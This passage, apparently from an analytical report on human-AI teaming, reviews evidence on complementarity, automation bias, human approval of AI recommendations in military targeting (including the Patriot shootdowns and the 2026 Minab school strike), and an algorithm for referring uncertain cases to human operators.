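The follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Pairs again beat humans alone, with an average effect of +0.53, and again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with an average effect of −0.35. The second estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), so it does not show that the loss has grown since 2024. Removing eight outlying experiments changed that estimate to −0.20.

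Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI's performance alone, so the other 397 could not show whether human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone. Pairs did better when the human and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This result favours hybrid designs, but the comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

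AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions at first screening and 83% at full reading, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis excludes preprints, and peer review takes months, so many of the experiments presumably used models that are no longer the strongest available.

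Three papers from 2026 look at individual questions instead of averages across studies, and measure how much there is to gain:

- Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Their basic method of combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.
- *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that committees of people working without AI help were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items. The AI alone scored 65.3%, so a perfect way of choosing between them would reach 78.0%. The methods tested did not consistently achieve any of that gain.
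- *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that on forecasting questions, human and model errors do not naturally differ in the way complementarity needs. Prompting the models to make different errors from humans had little effect.

On the safety tasks at least, human and AI errors differ enough that combining their answers could greatly improve accuracy, but it is hard to know which to trust. Xu and colleagues found that the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On items where the AI was unsure, they showed people its two most likely answers. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, but mainly because people adopted correct suggestions, and they rarely caught the AI's mistakes.

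*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a system that used the AI's confidence to divide fact-checking-style items between the AI and human raters. The system was more accurate than either alone. A later section covers how to choose which cases go to a human.

The experiments may also underestimate what trained operators could do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Participants therefore had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI.

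Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the average effect of working together, compared with the better of the human or AI alone, was +0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. The positive figure is based on 24 results, and the true effect may be zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. If the effect is real, simulator training should help crews, because an instructor can reveal the right answer after each trial. Operators on real missions may wait months to learn whether a contact was hostile, or may never find out.

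### A simulated chemical spill

Few experiments compare whole designs on something resembling a mission. *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) simulated a large chemical spill in a city, which teams had 60 minutes to contain. Six people with expertise in fields such as emergency response and chemical engineering took part, working in teams of three. The five AI agents were all built on the same language and image model.

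The study compared four arrangements and averaged the results over 20 runs of each. In the first, humans worked alone with maps, spreadsheets and a chat room. In the second, AI agents ran the response by themselves. In the third, a form of approval by consent, the agents wrote a complete plan that the human commander could only accept or reject. In the fourth, a hybrid design, software assigned each task to a human or an AI agent, and the humans could overrule the software.

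| | Humans only | AI only | AI plans, commander accepts or rejects | Tasks shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 185.4 | 240.1 | 112.9 | 31.5 |
| Misallocated resources | 8.1% | 42.5% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Time to contain a spill | 55.2 min | 24.1 min | 41.8 min | 29.5 min |

The humans sent few teams to the wrong place but acted too slowly, while the AI agents acted fast but often wrongly. Slow and wrong decisions both led to deaths in the simulation, so counting only wrong decisions would have made the human team look much better than it was. The accept-or-reject team had fewer casualties than the humans or the AI alone, but it misallocated more than twice as many resources as the humans did. The team that shared tasks had fewer casualties and misallocated fewer resources than either the humans or the AI alone, though the AI alone was still faster.

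Sharing the tasks was not enough on its own. Replacing the shared display of the situation with a chat log raised casualties to 142.8, more than under accept-or-reject. Removing the agents' explanations and the structured way for humans to respond raised casualties to 119.5.

These results come from a single preprint with only six participants. Each arrangement was run 20 times, but each participant must have taken part in more than 20 runs on average, so the runs are not independent. The preprint does not give the order of the arrangements, and practice could have favoured whichever came last. The accept-or-reject condition was also unusually rigid, since the agents had to start over after every rejection. The experiment makes it plausible that a good hybrid design can do better than either a human or an AI alone, but other groups would need to repeat it with more people before anyone relied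 on the sixfold drop in casualties.

### A flight simulator without an AI-only condition

STAR-SKY is a simulator for studying how a pilot and an AI can share control of an aircraft. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, including manual, advised and automatic modes, and reports results from a pilot study. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a mission to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles.

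Participants in the study missed 33.3% of strikes with no assistance, 12.5% with an autopilot they could switch on themselves, and 8.3% when an AI recommended taking over altitude and heading and they could accept or refuse. Overall performance scores rose in the same order, from 64% to 81% to 89%.

The automatic mode was not among these conditions, so the study can show augmentation but not complementarity. The advised flight also always came last in each of two rounds of the same mission, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Paul and colleagues do not report the number of participants or any significance tests. Their averages are consistent with as few as eight flights per condition, with three strikes each. In that case, the difference between the autopilot and the AI adviser would be a single missed strike.

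People may also work differently with a partner they believe is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI team member. These teams still did worse than all-human teams, and the gap grew as the task became harder. The AI's errors may therefore not explain all of the loss in mixed teams.

### Why the advantage shrinks as the AI improves

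The next table shows what happens with the same 100 contacts when the AI gets better and the human stays at 80%, again assuming independent errors.

| AI accuracy | Largest possible gain over the better of the two | Disagreements in which the human is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 points | 63% |
| 80% | 16 points | 50% |
| 90% | 8 points | 31% |
| 95% | 4 points | 17% |
| 99% | 0.8 points | 4% |

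As the AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a human and an AI together to do better than either alone, because fewer AI errors are left to correct and a growing share of disagreements are the human's mistakes. At 99% AI accuracy, the two disagree on about 21 contacts in 100, and the AI is wrong on fewer than one of these. To improve the result, the human would have to override the AI on that one and accept its answer on nearly all the others. Even a careful operator who overrides only when fairly sure could easily lower the score.

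*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. A very weak AI can mislead the human more than it helps, and a very strong one does better by itself, so the two together can do better than either alone only within a range of AI ability. This range narrows as the human and the AI rely more on the same information. If their information overlaps little, the range has no lower limit, and even a weak AI can help.

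This suggests giving the human information that the AI does not have. An operator who reads the same radar track as the software will probably repeat many of its errors, but one who has just spoken to the aircraft's crew by radio may know something that no improvement to the software would reveal.

### Rare and novel cases

A defender of human review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure, because the human is there for unusual cases. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The formula may be more accurate than the observer on ordinary evenings and still be wrong on the evening he breaks his leg.

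Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases are unusual. The AI is right on 99% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, while the human is right on 90% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones. Overall, the AI scores 97.8% and the human 89.6%. If the human takes over the unusual cases, the combined score is 98.4%, only 0.6 points above the AI alone, but errors on unusual cases fall from 12 to 6. If each of those errors costs 50 times as much as a routine one, this cuts the total cost of errors almost in half.

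The argument is sound, but it assumes that someone or something will recognise the unusual cases and that the human will be better at them. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested human-AI teams in three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams did not outperform the AI alone. The study used older systems, so it cannot settle the question for current ones, but it shows that being human is not enough of an advantage on unfamiliar cases. The operators in the third DASH sprint also struggled with problems outside their training.

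Melih and colleagues describe an unexpected second explosion 28 minutes into the simulation. The human-only team took six and a half minutes to notice it. In the accept-or-reject team, the AI agents detected it and wrote a new plan within four minutes, but the commander did not understand the sudden change and rejected the plan, which delayed the response by another eight minutes. In the team that shared tasks, a human specialist assessed the danger while an AI agent simulated the spread of the chemical, and the commander approved a plan after about two minutes. The preprint gives no timeline for the AI-only team and labels the figure for this event a "placeholder", so the episode is at best an illustration. The human specialist helped in this episode because the software had given them a specific question early on, while the commander who saw only a finished plan slowed the response.

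## Approval: whether a human catches the AI's mistakes

Many rules for high-stakes AI require a human to approve each action. In spring 2026, as Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured the US Senate that humans make the decisions and that AI makes no lethal ones. His assurance only settles who gives the order. For human approval to prevent mistakes as well, four premises have to hold:

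1. The approver has enough time to check the recommendation.
2. The approver has information that the AI lacks.
3. The approver judges the case independently of the AI's answer.
4. The approver can say no without paying a penalty for it.

An approver who has a free hour but only the same out-of-date photograph as the AI will probably approve the same wrong target. If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%. In practice the premises tend to fail together, because a rushed approver also has less chance to look for new information and more reason to rely on the AI. The second premise is the least strict, since a person may read the same evidence better than the AI.

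Approval also has a legal purpose. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI can be used in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A signature shows who is responsible even if the person signing never catches an error. But it seems unfair to blame someone who could not realistically have caught the error.

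### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, such as an operator accepting the label "hostile" for an airliner. It can also lead to errors of omission, where a person misses something, such as an attacking aircraft, because the software did not flag it. Requiring approval for every proposed action offers some protection against errors of commission, but little against errors of omission, because in those cases the software makes no proposal for the approver to reject.

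*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured how often people notice events that a software aid misses and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Students monitored gauges, which were always correct, during a simple simulated flight. Some also had an aid that pointed out events and told them what to do. Students with the aid responded to about 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

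Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed 25 airline pilots a false engine fire warning in a simulator. The pilots shut down the engine although the other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered a further sign of fire that had never appeared. An approver may therefore sincerely report checking a recommendation that they never really checked, so interviews are a weak way to investigate an accident.

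The largest experiment on military-type decisions is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser was highly competent, and others read that it was less competent.

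Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also made a difference. If the pattern applies to soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at catching its mistakes than no course. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the study did not assign knowledge of AI at random, so something else about the knowledgeable group could explain the result.

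People don't always defer to machines. The clinicians in the diagnostic studies described earlier often overruled an AI that was right, perhaps because they had spent years learning to diagnose. The students in the flight simulation, by contrast, had only just learned their task and were watching several displays at once.

### Fast advice and slow advice

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a preprint from May 2026, Baker, Hinton and colleagues tested whether people use an AI's advice differently when it arrives later. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched dimly lit ground from a simulated drone. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, and they had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". The marker turned red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it didn't. The participants knew the AI could be wrong.

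One AI answered immediately, and the other was slower but more accurate. The overall scores in the table are calculated from the reported figures, assuming that each AI was exactly as accurate as it was programmed to be.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the AI's answer | None | 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| AI accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| Operator accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
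| Operator accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Operator accuracy overall (calculated) | 79% | 87% |
| Simulated eight-person team when the AI was wrong | 74.1% | 100% |

The baselines of 87.1% and 90.3% come from trials in which the AI was right. The participants never worked without an AI, so the study shows the difference between good and bad advice, but not how much bad advice hurts performance compared with no advice.

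Baker and colleagues' term "blind compliance" seems too strong for the response to the fast AI. With only two possible answers, an operator who always followed a false cue would score 0%. Operators scored 50.2%, so they gave the right answer despite the cue about half the time.

Even so, the operators added little as checkers. With the fast AI, they scored about one point more than the AI would have scored alone. With the slow AI, they scored almost three points less, because the correct answers they failed to adopt outweighed the false ones they caught.

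It is unclear why the slow AI's mistakes did less damage, because it was also the more accurate of the two. Since people usually rely more on a more accurate aid, the smaller effect of its mistakes suggests that the delay helped, perhaps by giving operators time to form their own view. But some operators may have pressed the button before the slow AI answered, rather than resisting its advice. The preprint also contradicts itself on whether the workload stayed the same in every block of trials.

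The participants' button presses were real, but the drone, the landscape and the AI's mistakes were artificial. The teams were also simulated. Participants worked alone, and a computer later combined their answers into every possible group of two, four, six or eight. The results are therefore not evidence about real crews, whose members can talk to each other.

The perfect score for the eight-person teams is also surprising. If eight people were each right 61.1% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 73% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from how the simulation used response times to weight the answers. The result for the fast AI is more plausible as a general warning that adding approvers helps less than expected when the same false cue misleads several of them.

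### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode it needs the operator's consent to fire, while in automatic mode it works by exception, firing unless the operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

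The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not compare their screen with the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

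A human did make the decision in this case, but had little time and almost no information beyond what the system showed. The crew had been trained on generic threats, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. Refusing to fire was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. All four premises were weak, and a rule requiring human approval would not have changed the outcome.

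Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the network displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and the crew was ordered to ready its launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to shoot. The crew had in effect approved an engagement by changing a setting, and had no time to cancel it.

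In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for the war Patriot was designed for, in which many missiles might arrive together and a few seconds' hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, however, the enemy fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past more than 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of classification errors made it likely that Patriot would eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

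The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. Automatic fire directly caused the second shootdown, but preventing the first would have required a working identification system, a link to other radars, or rules that allowed the crew to wait. Requiring the crew's consent before firing at every battery would have addressed only the second, and it would have made crews more vulnerable in the kind of attack the system was built for.

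### A thousand targets in 24 hours

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The main American targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated attack plans, including the munitions to use. Commanders still approved the strikes, so the decisions were AI-assisted, but software did much of the analysis and planning before approval.

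The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, gives reported totals of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the whole period. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI had helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

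The 86 seconds are not the time an approver spent on each target. Reviewers work in parallel, so the average review time depends on how many there are and how long they work:

review time per target = (number of reviewers × hours each works) / number of targets

The strike rate alone can't show that anyone was rushed, because the time available for each target also depends on the number of reviewers and their hours. One reviewer with 12 hours for 1,000 targets would have 43 seconds for each. Forty reviewers would have almost 29 minutes, and twice that if they started a day earlier. If several people had to check each target in turn, each would have less time.

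Many targets were also ready before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who explain that fixed sites usually come from a list Centcom has built over decades. Human reviewers would then check them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. AI mostly helps with moving or previously unknown targets, which leave less time to prepare.

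Still, some evidence suggests that time was short. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first assault had compressed the time for finalising targets. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Because the order was to strike as much as possible on the first day, at least some of the time saved evidently went into a faster and larger attack instead of checking.

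In September 2026, witnesses raised the same concern before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, saying that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They said an approver may lack the time or information to question a recommendation, or have no real ability to challenge the AI. These problems match the first, second and fourth premises. The testimony is a warning from critics and does not measure how often approval failed in Iran.

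### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still classified it as military.

An approver would have needed a recent satellite image, and ideally an older one to compare it with. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. According to the Los Angeles Times, an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images that did not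 show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the officials' images were less detailed or somewhat older than reported. Either way, someone in the military had the right information, but it did not reach the people who approved the strike.

Albergotti's sources therefore blame human analysts and argue that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. An internet search could have found the school, and image-comparison software could have detected the new walls. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) similarly say the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the humans may have been unable to keep up.

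The officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry agree that the underlying intelligence was outdated, but add that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent information. If these staff took the lack of a flag as a sign that the data was sound, they made an error of omission. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be correct if analysts left an error in the database and others later assumed that the software would have found it.

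The public findings concern verification more than AI. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found a targeting error based on outdated coordinates from another defence agency. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In its view, the United States had acted recklessly by failing to confirm that the building was a military target (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission also found that the school itself was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

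The evidence that people relied too heavily on AI still depends on anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. The published accounts do not settle whether Maven's AI raised the school's priority, what the approvers saw on their screens or how long they looked at it. It is also unclear whether a slower, fully human process would have caught the error, which had been in the database for years.

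Even a full inquiry may not be able to answer such questions without good records. In the opinion piece *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) notes that the US defence department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes in Iraq in 2024. To find out whether approval works, investigators need a log of what the software recommended, what information it displayed, and when and why the human agreed.

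### The price of saying no

There is much less evidence on the fourth premise, that an approver can refuse without a penalty. Refusals may be unpopular even when the approver is doing a useful job, because most of them can be mistaken. Suppose an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 recommendations, and an approver stops 60% of the 20 wrong ones but also 5% of the right ones. The approver will refuse 61 recommendations, 12 correctly and 49 by mistake.

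A commander who reviews the record will see that four out of five of the approver's refusals were wrong. If each mistaken refusal delays a strike by an hour and each correct one prevents a strike on a school, the approver is extremely valuable. But the delays are visible the same day, while nobody may ever learn about the disasters that were avoided, so an approver who wants to look competent has a reason to agree more often.

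The penalty can also be physical, as it was for the Patriot crew, or it can come from pressure to keep up. Albergotti reports a worry that reviewers will give in to pressure and approve targets without enough time to check whether civilians would be in danger.

The number of people whose job is to raise objections also matters. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The Los Angeles Times reports that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Such a review wasn't mandatory and might also have missed the school. But the cuts left fewer people who could object to a target as part of their job, without having to confront a superior.

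Incentives can also reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation-bias errors than the others. A military unit could use the same effect by asking approvers to explain a sample of their approvals as well as their refusals, since approving is always less work when only refusals need an explanation.

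### Better approval, or less of it

People who accept these problems draw opposite conclusions from them. Cowen and Williams want to make the approver work harder. They prefer consent to exception, and propose that the system display the separate steps behind a recommendation. It would also make the user criticise the recommendation, ask what would happen if an assumption were wrong, and plan for that case. For a target like the school, the software could block approval until the operator entered the date of the latest image and named one piece of evidence that the site might be civilian.

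Their essay offers no data, but an experiment outside the military gives the idea some support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before they could use an AI's advice, such as by asking for their own answer first. Across 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that lets its users choose the interface will probably lose the benefit.

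Forced critique also takes time. Five minutes of it for each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 working hours, or seven people on a 12-hour shift. That labor costs very little compared with the strikes when targets are chosen days or years in advance, but a Patriot crew with one minute to decide can't do it.

Software can also do some of the checking. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. This is probably an improvement, because fatigue does not affect how well software compares old photographs with new ones. But it also gives staff more reason to expect a warning, which makes it easier to overlook an error that the functions miss.

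Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, disagrees. In a July 2026 discussion reported in *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026), he argued that machines can outperform human operators in some situations, and that the AI should act in those cases. The drone experiment gives this argument some support, because having a human check the slow AI lowered the score. Fast defensive tasks support it too. The Washington Institute reports that a US general credits AI with cutting the time for threat information to reach aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A one-minute approval step would make that wait at least 20 times longer, and a false warning would usually harm the crew much less than a late one.

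Kendall's rule depends on someone showing that the machine performs better at the task. Military Times, citing Pentagon data published in 2024, reports that human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may be much better, but on those figures, Kendall's rule would have left target identification to humans, especially in bad weather.

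Performance measures also have to match the purpose of the decision. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A machine could outperform people at finding targets and still be poor at selecting which ones to strike. Because the same software handles thousands of cases, one fault could affect many strikes before anyone noticed it, whereas a tired analyst's mistake usually affects only the targets that analyst reviews.

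## Referral: choosing which decisions go to the human

A person who has to approve a thousand recommendations can give little attention to each. A hybrid design sends the person only the cases where their attention should do the most good, so it needs a rule for finding those cases. The AI's uncertainty alone is not enough to identify them, because an operator who would only be guessing can't help with an uncertain case. Kaza and colleagues, who built the radar screen described at the start, derived a rule that combines the AI's uncertainty with the human's error rates and how serious each kind of mistake is.

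### The referral index

For each contact, the software first calculates p, the probability that it is hostile given its readings. Suppose 20% of contacts are hostile, and a certain combination of speed and altitude occurs in 60% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 100 contacts, 12 hostile and 8 harmless ones will have that combination, so p is 12/20, or 0.6.

If the software labels the contact itself, it picks the label with the lower expected cost. With the experiment's penalties of 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm:

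AI's cost = the smaller of 12 × p and 8 × (1 − p)

The first term is the expected cost of calling the contact harmless, and the second is the expected cost of calling it hostile. They are equal at p = 0.4, and the software calls the contact hostile when p is higher.

If a human labels the contact, the cost depends on how often the human errs, which in turn depends on the task load w, the number of contacts the software refers in that round. With TPR(w) and FPR(w) as the human's true and false positive rates at that load:

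human's cost = 12 × p × (1 − TPR(w)) + 8 × (1 − p) × FPR(w)

Referral itself costs nothing here, so the referral index is simply the difference between the two costs:

R(p, w) = AI's cost − human's cost

A positive index means human review should save points. An operator who follows the decision tree perfectly has rates of 87% and 4.6%. At p = 0.4, the AI's expected loss is 4.8 points and the human's is 12 × 0.4 × 0.13 + 8 × 0.6 × 0.046, or about 0.84, so the software should refer the contact. At p = 0.02, the AI's expected loss is 0.24 and the human's is 0.39, so the software should keep it. The table adds two more cases.

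| p | AI's cost | Human's cost | Referral index | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.15 | AI |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.49 | +0.71 | Human |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 0.84 | +3.96 | Human |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.44 | −0.64 | AI |

Let p be the AI's estimate of the probability that a contact is hostile. The AI is 90% confident in its label at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, but only the contact at p = 0.1 goes to the human. The AI would label that contact harmless and risk a miss, which carries a heavy penalty. At p = 0.9 it would label the contact hostile and risk a false alarm, which carries a smaller penalty, while the human, who doesn't know the AI's estimate, would miss 13% of hostile contacts. With these rates and penalties, human review is worthwhile for p between about 0.03 and 0.83.

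### How many cases to refer

To find the best set of referrals, start with the total cost if the software labelled every contact itself. Each referral lowers that total by the contact's index:

total cost = sum of the AI's costs for all contacts − sum of the indices of the referred contacts

The first sum does not depend on which contacts go to the human. If w is fixed, the human's error rates are fixed too, and so is every index. Referring the w contacts with the highest indices then gives the lowest total, because swapping any of them for a contact with a lower index would raise the total.

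The software chooses the load, w, by trying every permitted value. For each one, it recalculates the indices with the human's error rates at that load and adds up the w highest. It then uses the load with the largest sum. The experiment allowed loads from 6 to 15, so a batch of 30 contacts needs 300 index calculations. An exhaustive search would compare more than a billion ways of splitting the batch between human and software.

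Referring every contact with a positive index can save less than referring only some of them, because each extra referral can make the human less accurate on all the others. Kaza and colleagues found that people's error rates roughly matched a simple model in which an operator finishes ten contacts in two minutes and the system labels the rest at random. Suppose a batch has 12 contacts with p = 0.3 and the others are not worth referring. If the software refers ten of the 12, the human saves 2.87 points on each, or 28.7 in total. If it refers all 12, each index is still positive, at about 2.2, but the total saving falls to 26.7 because two contacts now get a random label instead of the AI's.

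Under the same model, an operator with 15 contacts has a true positive rate of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 20%. The range of p worth referring shrinks to between 0.15 and 0.68. A busy operator should therefore get only the more doubtful contacts.

### The radar-screen experiments

Before testing the algorithm, Kaza and colleagues had to measure how people's error rates change with task load. In the first experiment, 28 people did three practice rounds and then 24 rounds of two minutes each, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts per round and rests in between. The researchers kept data only from the 18 people who completed at least 55% of their contacts. They averaged the error rates at each of the four loads and interpolated to estimate the rates at other loads.

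The second experiment used 15 new people, 14 of whom passed the same test. The software started with batches of 30 contacts and labelled those it kept with its own, simpler tree (true and false positive rates of 81% and 18%). It divided each batch twice, once under each of two policies, and each division was used in a separate round. The informed policy used the algorithm to choose which contacts to refer. The blind policy referred seven contacts at random, because seven had been the best fixed number for random referral in the first experiment. Over 12 rounds of each, the informed policy referred between 70 and 100 contacts and the blind policy 84, so the human workload was similar.

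The informed policy had a lower average cost than the blind one. A paired t-test comparing each person's average cost under the two policies gave t = 25.61 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). With 14 people, the average reduction was therefore almost seven times its standard deviation across participants, so nearly everyone must have benefited. The t-test result doesn't give the size of the reduction in points, and the mean costs appear only in a chart. In computer simulations with artificial operators, the informed policy's cost was at least 15% lower than the blind policy's in all 25 set-ups.

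The simulations also included a policy that referred a fixed number of cases, chosen by their index. It did almost as well as the full algorithm, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right cases rather than from adjusting their number. An organisation could therefore give its operators a steady load without losing much of the benefit.

Kaza and colleagues report a second test, of worst-case performance (t = 4.99). As printed, it adds a standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracts one from the informed policy's, which makes the informed policy look better. A real worst-case test would do the opposite, so this result adds little evidence.

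Random referral is also an easy policy to beat. The experiment had no arm in which the software simply referred the contacts it was least sure about, and that rule might have picked many of the same ones. It had no fully human or AI-only arm either, so it can't show complementarity. (A later section puts all three designs through one example with these figures.)

The set-up also gave the human an advantage that real operators may lack. The experimenters made the software's tree by merging branches of the human's tree, so the human always had finer information than the software about a referred contact. Each batch contained five contacts from each of the six endpoints of the software's tree, but on a real mission the share of doubtful contacts would vary, and a batch might contain 20 of them or none.

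Excluding the slowest participants probably also made the human look better. The first experiment excluded 10 of its 28 participants, those with the most unfinished contacts. Some may not have been trying, which would justify excluding them, but others may have been overloaded, which is the effect the experiment was supposed to measure. In the simple model, an operator who finishes only half the contacts has rates of about 69% and 27%, and the range worth referring shrinks to between 0.21 and 0.61. Software that assumed the better rates would send this operator many contacts it should have kept.

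### What the operator should see

Participants in the radar experiments saw neither the software's label nor its value of p. Withholding these keeps their judgement independent, which is part of what makes human approval useful, but it also discards information. Kaza and colleagues justify the choice by the limited time an operator has for each contact.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what to tell the human about a referred case. They showed 198 people photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether an animal was present. The AI had referred all 80 photographs. For each, participants saw the AI's prediction, a message that the AI had deferred, both or neither.

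Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they knew only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Showing the AI's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy fell most when the AI was wrong and people saw its prediction without being told it had deferred. In that case, only 41.9% of answers were right.

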